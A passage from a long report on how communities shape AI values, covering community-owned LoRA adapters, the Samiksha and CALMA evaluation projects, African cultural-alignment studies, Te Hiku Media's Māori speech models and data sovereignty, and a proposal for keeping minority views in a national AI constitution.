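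Peter and Devlin develop the argument with two hypothetical cases. The first is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. They want a public body or another trusted third party to oversee it, with political parties and citizens taking part, and they want the chatbot to present a range of reasonable views. If every political party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only what they already believed.

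The second case concerns video game characters from marginalized communities. Each community could train its own portrayal, license it to the game company and withdraw it if the story turned out to be insulting, without needing any other community to agree. A group that disliked its community's version could make another.

Following a proposal by Kush Varshney, they suggest that communities do this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large table of numbers W inside the model, the community trains two small tables, B and A, and the model uses

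W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The community can keep B and A in a small file and decide who may use it. Training on many examples of a community's own writing might also teach a model a concept that a one-line principle names but doesn't explain.

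That would address two weaknesses of Community Models, but Peter and Devlin acknowledge that it takes data, money and skills that many communities lack. They add that a compressed portrait can turn into a stereotype. One can't combine a file for "elderly" with a file for "working class" and assume that the result represents elderly working-class people. A community might also use its model to promote violence against others, so they expect that game companies will need to do some moderation. Both cases are thought experiments, and nobody has yet shown that a community would be satisfied with a portrayal made this way.

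The parole example doesn't match either case neatly. In the election case, a public body protects people from private companies' influence, whereas on parole the public body has power over the people who need advice. By Peter and Devlin's reasoning, that favours a model that parolees own and the office can't edit, much like the one Second Life made. The game case also addresses the problem of distribution, since players meet the character without seeking it out. An independent adviser for people on parole would still need a way to reach its users, perhaps through legal aid offices or the houses themselves.

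### After November 2025

The organisation published its code and invited others to build on it. One reader of the post replied that the work could help schools with different rules and cultures adapt and audit their AI, and linked to a project on teaching mathematics. Schools are the sort of institution the post had recommended, but the reader only expressed interest, and no school or other institution appears to have adopted the framework since.

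The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, published five weeks later, doesn't mention Community Models, and no later title on the organisation's blog, up to October 2026, refers to it. The organisation has instead put much of its effort into evaluations in which people outside the AI companies help decide what to test the companies' models for.

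## Evaluation criteria set by communities: Samiksha and CALMA

In the summer of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work, to build a test for chatbots. They called it Samiksha, a word of Sanskrit origin meaning "careful examination". They wanted Indian civil-society groups and ordinary speakers of Indian languages to help decide what the test should cover and what counts as a good answer.

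That decision is a value input, as an example in CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* shows. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail, but she wants to be safe. A chatbot replies in English that she can complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate under a 2005 law. CIP expects most benchmarks to pass this answer, but prefers one that offers her a confidential helpline or explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him. A magistrate can grant such an order under the same law, so the two replies point to much the same remedy, but only CIP's addresses her fears. A reply gets credit for that on a test only if someone has written a criterion for it.

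Unlike a training rule, a test doesn't change the model by itself. But anyone who can send questions to a commercial model can test it, while a community needs the developer's cooperation to add a training rule. Test scores can also become training goals. In *Samiksha*, their report on the full-scale version, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues note that developers fine-tuning a model can use an automated grader that closely matches human preferences.

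The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, built a chatbot to give women from an underserved community advice on sexual and reproductive health. Researchers tested it on 637 questions from HealthBench, a large medical benchmark. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) reports that HealthBench's scoring, which rests on Western guidelines and assumptions, marked regionally and culturally appropriate answers as incorrect. A developer who trusted those scores could have made the chatbot worse for its users.

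### Where Samiksha's questions came from

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2026) describes Samiksha's pilot, which covered health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations were unpaid and could spare only a few hours. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight topics, such as maternal health and care of the elderly, and wrote sample questions for each.

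Karya then recruited fifteen native speakers, five per language, to write questions they might really ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They earned ten rupees a question and wrote 810. One question was about how to complain about a local health centre whose staff demanded money for everything. In another, a woman who had given birth by caesarean wanted a normal delivery next time, and mentioned that everybody had started saying it was time for a second child. The samples influenced some of the questions; one about snakebite led to several about rat bites.

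Fourteen of the fifteen had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. Many of the organisations serve low-income and rural patients, who had a say mainly through the organisations' representatives. The representatives warned that their own views could not replace those of actual users.

One question concerns elderly women who say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth, while hospital doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth, so the elders are right. Hamna and colleagues, however, present this as a tension between family elders and hospital protocol, one of several dilemmas in which traditional belief conflicts with modern medicine. A rater who assumed out of prejudice that the doctors must know better would do the elders a testimonial injustice.

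### From the organisations' advice to a score

The organisations had definite ideas about good answers, which the researchers reduced to four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and a balance of completeness and brevity. These criteria would suit a chatbot anywhere, but for the larger version the team added local and cultural knowledge. They also kept criteria for language and content and replaced accuracy with trust.

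| What the health organisations wanted | Criterion in the pilot | Criterion in the larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing details first | None | None |
| Reassure without prescribing | None | None |
| Consider the user's family and social setting | None | Local and cultural knowledge, in part |
| Use accessible, relatable language | Clarity | Language quality |
| Inform without overwhelming | Completeness and brevity | Content quality |

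The first row matters most. The organisations said that users often leave out important details, so a good reply begins by asking for them. The pilot allowed only one reply per question, and coordinators told the writers to include enough context. The team had also prepared 260 questions from the logs of a working chatbot, but left them out of the scoring because they relied too much on unstated context, even though the organisations' advice would have made the most difference on those questions.

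The larger version may even penalise a chatbot for following that advice. Raters tick any faults they see in the content. An answer with no faults scores 3, an answer with one scores 2, and an answer with two or more scores 1. A reply that only asks where the user lives has two of the listed faults, because it doesn't fully answer the question and is missing important details. Yet Bhat and colleagues themselves say a follow-up question would have been the stronger response when someone asked about the services at an unnamed village health centre.

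The pilot's raters found it hard to judge accuracy, so the team later asked whether raters would trust an answer. But people can trust a wrong answer. According to CIP, domain experts and civil-society partners also reviewed a sample of the ratings and agreed with them. CIP's example of a protection order suggests why this check is useful. Getting such an order is different from sending a husband to jail, but a lawyer would probably add that he can go to prison for breaking it.

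### What the raters found

In the pilot, 23 native speakers compared answers from three models and also scored each answer separately. They preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, strongly in Hindi and Kannada and slightly in Malayalam. Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, came second in all three languages, and Meta's Llama 3.1 came last.

The larger version has 23,785 questions in eleven languages, on health, law, education and finance. Native speakers rated fourteen models, all of which now have successors. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the highest average, 2.68 out of 3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 the lowest, about 2.43. But when raters chose the better of two answers shown side by side, GPT-5 came second. Bhat and colleagues found GPT-5's answers long and not local enough. Raters may find more faults in a long answer when they check it against a list, yet think it thorough when they see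 it next to a shorter one. How the team asked for judgements therefore affected the ranking about as much as the choice of criteria could have.

Hindi answers averaged 2.65 and Indian English answers 2.61, with lower averages in Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi. Different people rated each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from stricter raters. The best and worst models were 0.73 points apart in Assamese and 0.17 in Kannada.

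Local and cultural knowledge, the criterion missing from the pilot, separated the models most, with a gap of 0.30 between best and worst, followed closely by language quality at 0.26. For example, when asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment apps from Bangladesh, where people also speak Bengali. Another user wrote that his employer had never put his salary in writing and that he felt stuck and unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested raising it with human resources, resigning and claiming unpaid wages. That advice may all be true, but it doesn't account for the situation he described, much as the ordinary chatbots didn't account for what it meant to be on parole.

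### Letting people name the values: CALMA

Samiksha's raters worked with criteria that researchers had derived from other people's advice. In CALMA, Soni and colleagues tried to let participants set the criteria. They argue that studies such as STELA, which used preselected conversations, can steer people towards values the researchers already had in mind.

CALMA has four stages. Participants first learn about the setting in which people will use the model, and practise the method on examples from an unrelated setting. They then talk to the model about anything they like within the intended setting. Next, they label the values they see in its answers and group similar labels. Finally, they meet to agree on axes, which are dimensions for judging the model. An axis such as "complexity" doesn't specify how complex an answer should be.

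The pilot concerned a history assistant for high-school students. Eleven MIT students, all US citizens, and fifteen working professionals from India took part. The MIT students all labelled the same short account of Thanksgiving, which described the Pilgrims sharing a harvest meal with the Wampanoag. Their labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". A fixed question about accuracy would have recorded only the first.

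Both groups often used the word "bias". The Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students emphasised race, slavery and the treatment of Native Americans. Soni and colleagues warn that counting the labels alone would miss this difference. The two groups did overlap, since both used the labels "colonial bias" and "religious bias". They had also chosen different subjects. The MIT students asked about the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X, while the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Some of the difference may therefore come from the topics rather than from different ideas of bias.

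By the end of the discussions, neither group had an axis called "bias". The MIT group had "cultural context", which includes whether the model distinguishes minority from majority perspectives on an event. The Indian group had "inclusive", which mentions the perspectives of coloniser and colonised, and "fact/power", which concerns whether a claim is accurate and what sources of power support it. These axes are much more specific than "bias" about what to look for, and a standard accuracy score would not measure "fact/power". The change is good evidence that discussion helped people work out their concepts.

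The researchers still had some influence. They chose the history assistant and, before the discussion, arranged the labels on a digital board by similarity of meaning. Early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", so the team changed the training until people named values. One participant doubted that an axis can be separated from a preference, since people tend to notice a quality when they have a view about it.

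CALMA's pilot provides little evidence about epistemic injustice, because Soni and colleagues did not choose either group for being marginalized. They did not try to make the groups representative, men were over-represented in both, and the paper states that the axes can't represent any community's preferences. English-speaking professionals are not a marginalized group within India, though they may well find that a chatbot treats American history as the default. No one used the axes to train or test a model.

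In an earlier study, *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used a method between free conversation and preselected samples. They asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to suggest prompts for image generators and then discuss the results in open-ended focus groups. One participant from Pakistan distinguished between whether the model recognised a historical figure and whether it then drew that figure in an Orientalist style. Because the researchers picked the images, they called the study community-centred rather than participatory.

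### Whose words for what went wrong?

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people from one community can find shared words for a model's failures. The study recruited 19 people from five African communities: Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana. Participants read illustrated, AI-written stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in their own communities, and marked the words and parts of images that did or didn't fit. Each community then held three two-hour discussions, and the first was partly meant to establish a shared vocabulary.

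Participants explained precisely what was wrong with the stories. AmaXhosa readers found one that treated *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. A Xichangana reader objected to a character wearing a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful, and another noticed that the Portuguese used verb forms typical of Brazil. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa participants independently picked out *sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, as out of place. Readers also complained about stories that contained no mistakes, and one described such a story as something "anybody from any culture could narrate". Samiksha's raters made a similar complaint about generic advice, and a checklist of errors would catch neither problem.

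Five of the researchers then sorted these remarks into eight kinds of failure and gave them names such as "substitution", "register conflation" and "omission". They had also supplied the categories for marking the stories. So the discussions brought out concepts that people in each community shared, but the researchers chose the published vocabulary. In Carmita Wood's group, by contrast, the women chose the term themselves and could use it in their campaign. Ochieng and colleagues don't report whether the participants adopted any of the eight names, or whether their scores were closer together after the discussions.

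### Can a language model apply a community's criteria?

People can't rate every answer from every new model, so both Samiksha and the story study also used language models as judges. In Samiksha's pilot, the judges gave nearly everything close to full marks. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, which means a judge's scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores. The two judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, agreed better with each other, with a correlation of about 0.40. Hamna and colleagues conclude that such judges can't replace people here. But they don't report how well two people agreed about the same answer, so part of the gap may be ordinary human disagreement, which can be large even among experienced people, as the Uli annotators showed.

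Cultural relevance, the criterion that matters most for local users, is also the hardest to automate. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge that sees only a question and an answer can't be expected to assess it meaningfully. A rater in Kolkata knows that a Bangladeshi payment app is no use to her, but a model that wrongly assumes the user lives in Bangladesh when answering could make the same mistake when judging. Training judges on the human ratings made them more reliable, but problems remained across languages.

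Some of the African results are more encouraging. Ochieng and colleagues had five newer models score stories on the same 0-to-100 scale as the participants. The models' scores correlated with the community's at between 0.82 and 0.89 for Luo stories and between 0.67 and 0.80 for Hausa stories. For AmaXhosa stories, none of the correlations was statistically reliable, although only two people had supplied the human scores. Xichangana readers gave their stories an average of 24.5, but the models scored them 36 to 45 points higher, so a developer who used only the models would have thought those stories fairly good.

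Correlation alone would not have shown how large that error was, because a judge can rank stories roughly correctly while scoring them all too high. Ochieng and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against each community's own scores before relying on it. This check keeps community members involved, and a developer would have to repeat it whenever the judge or the criteria changed.

### Who has to act on a bad score?

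CIP hopes that AI companies will use findings like Samiksha's to improve their models, and Anthropic has taken a step in that direction. When it opened its Bengaluru office in February, it announced that it was building evaluations with Karya and CIP on subjects such as agriculture and law, with help from experts at Indian nonprofits (Anthropic, 2026). It said the work "will inform how we improve future models" for speakers of Indian languages. It also intends to publish the evaluations, which would let outsiders run them on each new model and complain if the scores don't improve.

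The announcement doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release or give the nonprofits any say over what Anthropic fixes. Better scores would not prove that Anthropic had listened to the nonprofits either, because six months earlier the company had begun collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, and this had already improved its models. To show uptake, Anthropic would have to publish which failures the raters found and what it changed because of them.

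## Māori language data and the charge of extraction

Te Hiku Media builds its own models, so it does not have to persuade a developer to act on a bad score. It is a charity and radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and it belongs to five iwi, or tribes. It has recorded people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990, and now makes software that transcribes their speech. The Spinoff reported in 2022 that Te Hiku had to fend off corporations that wanted the recordings for their own Māori-language products.

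Critics also accuse well-meant projects of extraction, which means taking a community's knowledge or labour while others control and benefit from the result. Workshops and focus groups can do this just as web scrapers can.

### Ten days of recording

In 1913, 90% of Māori schoolchildren spoke te reo Māori natively, but by 1985 only 12% of Māori did, according to Hickey (2022), who interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about her reporting on the radio station Te Hiku Media. The station's archive preserves speakers from before the decline, but nobody could search thousands of hours of audio without transcripts, and typing them by hand was slow. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes how a 2018 grant let the staff start teaching computers the language. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, traces the research money to a Māori claim over radio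 spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding agreement of 1840.

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts, and there were very few in Māori. Te Hiku's staff explained the plan to elders and recorded them first, then invited everyone to contribute. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), an account of the campaign, puts the total at 310 hours. The group that submitted the most won $5,000. Te Mihinga Komen, an educator, recorded 4,000 phrases alone. She recalled Te Hiku's promise to contributors: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

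The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. By September 2024, Te Hiku reported 92% accuracy in Māori, or about one wrong word in twelve. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

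### The version they held back

An update to Te Hiku's speech recognition model lowered its error rate, but the organisation's language specialists refused to release it. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", a phrase with little meaning (*haka* is a dance). It also confused *ko* with *kua*, two short words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to accept that error because either word made a grammatical sentence. They treated the "wh" error as disqualifying because the model no longer recognised the speech of the people it was built for.

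The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of added English, in which an "h" sound is nearly always written with the letter h. They fixed it with about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech.

This case is unusually good evidence that a community's values were acted on. In 2013 elders met at a local marae, a communal meeting place, and confirmed that the station's purpose was to nurture the Māori language of its own region. About ten years later, a model's release was stopped because of that purpose, even though results on the standard measure favoured it. None of the projects that collected rules for chatbots can trace a community's priority so directly to a decision about a model.

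The specialists also wrote the transcription guidelines and chose the recordings for a benchmark, Te Taumata, so community members produced two kinds of value input. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) compares Te Taumata with FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark. FLEURS has four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Its sentences are translated from Wikipedia and mention Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Te Taumata has 37 speakers, and its most important part consists of four speakers born before 1930, who mostly learned Māori in homes without English. As Te Hiku's model improved on those four, it got worse on FLEURS.

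Te Hiku's comparisons of its model with OpenAI's and Meta's need some caution. The benchmark, Te Taumata, comes from Te Hiku's own archive and favours the northern dialect, which gives Te Hiku's model an advantage. Te Hiku also does not release the benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Why "ownership" is a poor translation

Te Hiku Media calls itself the kaitiaki of the recordings. The word comes from *tiaki*, to guard or care for, and the practice is called kaitiakitanga. Guardian, custodian and trustee come close, but Te Hiku's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* notes that the word has no specific English translation.

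An owner can normally sell, lock away or destroy a thing without explaining why. A kaitiaki's authority comes from a relationship and carries duties. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* quotes the scholar Merata Kawharu, for whom kaitiakitanga concerns the relationships that gods and ancestors have with their living guardians. The station therefore cares for a recording together with the speaker, the speaker's whakapapa (genealogy) and the speaker's ties to the station. An owner could delete the names and sell the audio as 300 hours of mixed Māori speech, but a kaitiaki who did that would discard much of what he was supposed to guard.

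A taonga is a treasure, which may be intangible. The Treaty upholds Māori authority over taonga. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and many Māori now regard data as one too. Tikanga, meaning Māori customs and protocols, governs who may use a taonga and for what. Some knowledge is tapu, or sacred, and not open to everyone.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that a people should govern data about itself. *Māori Data Sovereignty* gives the definition of Māori data used by Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network. The definition covers information from or about Māori and their environments, whoever collects it. The right to govern this data belongs to the group. Ordinary privacy law protects each person's records, but a company can still learn a good deal about a tribe from records its members individually agreed to share.

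Te Hiku turned these ideas into a set of Kaitiakitanga licences. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that people must sign a legally binding agreement before they can use the interface that connects outside software to Te Hiku's tools. They may not use it for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build collections of Māori text and speech. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload audio to the transcription service remain kaitiaki of that audio. Any benefit from the data should go back to its source.

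The licence carries an ordinary copyright notice in Te Hiku's name. If a company broke the terms, Te Hiku would probably have to sue as a copyright holder or a party to a contract, and could not base its claim on the ancestors. Carmita Wood had a similar difficulty when the unemployment office asked why she had left her job. Unlike her, Te Hiku has the concept it needs, but the court may only accept a different one.

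### Recordings that nobody had to ask for

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2% of Whisper's data, but it was more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

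Te Hiku's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from the data and then give that away. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that the developers work with Māori on how their data could be used, then retrain Whisper without the Māori recordings. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Retraining the multilingual models wouldn't have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

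### Three complaints in one charge

In her 2016 article *Epistemic Exploitation*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues that explaining one's own oppression is unpaid, emotionally tiring and usually unrecognised work that is hard to refuse. Refusing seems to confirm that the person asked is hostile or has no good answer, but if they agree, their listeners may doubt them and ask for more proof. AI adds a reason to comply, because if a community declines to explain itself, the model may go on describing it wrongly to millions of people.

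In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue that participation in AI can be co-opted, and that anyone planning it should ask who should mainly benefit. A company may consult people simply because their corrections improve a product. One of the paper's three case studies is the Māori recording campaign, whose organisers had to keep companies away from data that the community had made for itself.

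A stronger demand is that communities have epistemic autonomy in research, meaning that they choose the questions as well as answer them. Te Hiku did this when it decided that sounding like a native speaker mattered more than a good score on the FLEURS benchmark. The activists who labelled posts for Uli did not choose the question, because the decision to build a machine-learning tool came first.

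Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (2026), apply the charge of extraction to alignment itself. They define algorithmic exploitation as drawing value from human labour that AI needs but that stays economically invisible. They cite reports of Kenyan contractors who earned less than two dollars an hour for reading disturbing material to make a chatbot safer. They use "algorithmic dispossession" to describe how datasets, benchmarks and alignment procedures favour knowledge that a computer can easily process, while other ways of knowing drop out or change form.

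The charge of extraction covers separate complaints about unpaid labour, loss of control, and concepts taken out of context. The Māori cases help to distinguish these complaints because each can arise without the others.

Berenstain's worry depends on pressure and on who benefits, and neither was much of a problem in Te Hiku's campaign. The volunteers knew what they were building, could ignore the campaign without penalty and trusted the people who would keep the recordings. The campaign compares poorly with STELA on pay, because STELA paid every participant, while Te Hiku's prize, which works out at $16 for each recorded hour, went entirely to one group.

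Whisper is nearly the reverse. Māori lost the chance to decide whether the recordings should train a global product and on what terms. A complaint about wages would not address that loss, since the recordings were already on the web and nobody in Kaitāia did extra work for OpenAI.

The third complaint applies to FLEURS. Professional translators produced its sentences, presumably for a fee, and nobody had to take a recording without permission. But it translates "heavy traffic" with *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, and many of its sentences follow English grammar. Te Hiku fears that other developers will copy these mistakes, which proper pay and consent at every stage would not have prevented.

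### Keeping a concept or giving it away

Kaitiakitanga has already entered the shared stock of concepts once, when New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 used the word in environmental law. As a result, according to Te Hiku's article, people often take it to mean conservation. The public learned a Māori concept, but in a narrower form that suited the statute. Much the same could happen if an AI company put the word in a constitution. A model told to be "a good kaitiaki of the user's data" would probably protect passwords and delete files on request, but its training would not have to mention descendants or returning the benefits to an iwi.

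Withholding a concept also has drawbacks. General models keep what they have already learned from the web, including mistakes. An opinion piece published by the United Nations (2026) warns that AI may reduce thousands of Indigenous communities to a few stereotypes if their languages and knowledge are poorly represented in its data. As Te Hiku acknowledges, communities that hide knowledge from outsiders may also end up hiding it from their own members. This interrupts the passing on of knowledge, which guardians are there to protect. About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's iwi live outside the Far North, and a younger member in Auckland or Sydney may well ask a commercial chatbot about a phrase before looking for a tribal archive.

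Māori technologists differ in what they emphasise. *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dan Te Whenua Walker argued that Māori should help shape AI and not merely consume it. In November, Amber Craig ran a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit on what she called the colonial grab on Māori data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports her prediction that companies will make money from the data overseas, then sell it back to Māori as a service that tells them about their own knowledge and genealogy. She wants the data to stay in Māori hands. Someone could hold both views, but Māori contributions to widely used systems would make Walker's easier to act on and Craig's harder.

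Refusal complicates the sum that measured contributory injustice as G − M, where G is everything a group has to offer and M is the part that others have taken up. By that measure, a sacred genealogy that a family keeps private counts as a failure by everyone else. If W is the part the group chooses to keep, the shortfall that outsiders should answer for is

G − W − M.

A community with twelve concepts that keeps five and sees four taken up has a shortfall of three, where the older sum gave eight.

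The new sum, which subtracts withheld concepts, works only if the group really chose to withhold them. Kristie Dotson uses the term testimonial smothering for when people cut short what they say because they expect their audience to misunderstand it. A community that withholds a concept for that reason has made a sensible decision under bad conditions, and subtracting the concept would hide the injustice. Te Hiku explains in its licences that colonization held back Māori people's ability to develop and that open access would let colonization continue digitally. Te Hiku might therefore share at least some of what it keeps with a listener it had reason to trust.

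Outsiders can also learn from a community's refusal to share data. The conference that published *Fit for our purpose, not yours* asked whether readers could reproduce the results. Duncan and colleagues answered that they had described their method but would not share the benchmark, because they designed it for their language community and wanted to protect that community's sovereignty. They added that other people working on Māori speech contact them to collaborate and share tools. Researchers could learn from this answer that data can come with obligations, even though they didn't receive the data. A community that explains its refusal is taking part in the argument about how AI should work, though developers can still ignore what it says.

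### Payment

Payment is the most direct response to the complaint about labour, and chatbot companies should certainly pay the people who label abuse for them or explain parole to them. Zhang and Lu's Kenyan example shows that a wage doesn't resolve the complaint if it is tiny and the gains go elsewhere.

Payment also fits badly with guardianship. If a company buys an elder's recording, the fee could go to the speaker, her descendants, her iwi or the station that stored it, and a kaitiaki may feel that none of them is entitled to sell. When New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, agreed to give Te Hiku archive recordings for training, the archive that holds them first consulted Māori. One resulting condition was that nobody make money from the access. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), the recordings also had to have been broadcast already, they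 could not be reused beyond the agreement, and someone had to check whether the tools were getting better at dialects. In return, RNZ planned to use Te Hiku's tools in its own work.

### Licences

A licence gives the community control over people who need its permission. RNZ's agreement and the contract for Te Hiku's interface both work this way. New Zealand's government has copied the approach, at least on a small scale. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a public innovation lab uses the Kaitiakitanga licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Uli's open licence doesn't give the activists this control.

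But OpenAI never signed anything with Te Hiku, and a contract doesn't bind people who find the same speech elsewhere on the web. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Digital labels that state a community's wishes about its cultural material help museums and researchers who want to respect those wishes, but nobody can enforce the labels in court. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

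Te Hiku Media decides case by case, granting access if an applicant's intentions fit Māori values. This is flexible but hard for applicants to predict. According to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), its small team can't answer every request, so it gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. Te Hiku's ban on using its transcription tool to build Māori datasets makes no exception for Māori developers from other regions, who would presumably also have to ask for permission.

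One can fairly object that Te Hiku began with Mozilla's open-source software and now declines to be equally open. Te Hiku answers that open resources mostly help people with the means to exploit them. This seems right for the recordings. A company with a large data centre could have turned those 310 hours into a product long before most iwi could, so it would have benefited far more from open access.

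### Data commons

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that works on data governance, held a meeting in New York with Indigenous leaders, companies, foundations and researchers. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the conclusions that UNESCO published a month later. The main proposal was data commons, in which communities jointly set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions also included a call to move from inclusion to real decision-making power, starting at the earliest stages of design.

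Such a commons would restrict access to its data, much as a shared fishery has rules about who may fish and when. Its main attraction is that small language communities could share lawyers and negotiate together, which might spare each of them the many requests that Te Hiku describes. It wouldn't stop a company from scraping the web, and the meeting produced nothing binding. The follow-up programme offers six months of online training and mentoring to five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab also notes that Microsoft was among the conveners, since a technology company might want data whose terms of use the communities should be setting.

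### Models that a community owns

Te Hiku's own model addresses more of the objection about extraction than the other remedies do. Contributors know who runs the model, people who know the language decide when it is good enough, and outsiders can use the service without receiving the recordings. The model is also small enough to be practical, with 120 million parameters compared with 1.55 billion in the large versions of Whisper.

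A general chatbot, by contrast, needs far more text than exists in Māori, so a community would almost certainly have to start from a company's model, including whatever it had already learned from the web. The community would own the small add-on files that Peter and Devlin propose, but not the underlying model. A separate Māori model, however good, also does little for people who use the ordinary one.

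A private benchmark partly avoids this problem. Te Hiku can run Whisper on Te Taumata and publish the error rate while keeping the recordings, which puts some pressure on OpenAI without giving it anything to train on. The error rate would show that Whisper transcribes speech from the Far North poorly, but OpenAI would still have to ask for recordings of that speech to fix the problem.

Independence also costs money every year. New Zealand's science ministry agreed to fund Te Hiku's language platform for seven years from 2020, so the grant is almost over. In May 2026 the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan was discussing guardianship of a new synthetic Māori voice with the three iwi of the speaker, Katipa, because he thought they should be its guardians, not his university. A Wellington company had donated the hosting and computing power for one year.

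Storage may become easier to secure. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation, presented a storage network for Māori organisations in June 2026. The network is independent of government sites. Craig's community at Papawai Marae is working out how to recover data that others have taken about its land and water, and how to host it on that land. She is holding a gathering there from 11 to 13 December to discuss what should come next.

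## A proposal to keep minority views in a national AI constitution

Te Hiku Media can set its own standards because it runs its own model, but a language model built for a whole country's public services needs one set of rules for people who disagree. In Anthropic's public experiment, group-aware consensus left divisive statements out. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and two colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark propose writing the disagreement into the rules. They use Denmark as an example of a country that might build its own open-source model, and describe a constitution that citizens and developers would keep revising.

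Each provision would have a note listing its sources, its authors and the people they wrote it for. Beltoft and colleagues think Anthropic has moved in the wrong direction here. Its 2023 constitution drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the current one rests mostly on Anthropic's own arguments.

### Settled, contested or underdetermined

Any participant could propose a provision or object to one. A deliberative body, ideally a joint committee of developers and citizens, would then discuss each provision and give it one of three statuses.

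A provision is settled when the discussion converges and nobody has a serious objection to the wording. Beltoft and colleagues expect most of the text to be settled this way. Commitments based on human rights, and hard limits that any system must respect, are settled from the start.

A provision is contested when people still disagree in good faith after discussing it, and their disagreement follows differences in social position. For each contested provision, the constitution contains a main wording and one or more minority wordings, with a record of who proposed each one, when and why. The minority wordings have the same standing as the main one.

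A provision is underdetermined when the drafters deliberately leave a question open until someone uses the model. For example, a Danish model may operate in countries with different privacy laws. The constitution can require the model to obey whichever law applies, but can't resolve conflicts between those laws in advance.

Beltoft and colleagues want contested status to be rare, so the committee doesn't use it to avoid hard decisions. Anyone who proposes it must show that the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The committee reconsiders contested provisions at every scheduled review. It can return a provision to settled status if the disagreement has gone, or make a minority wording the main one.

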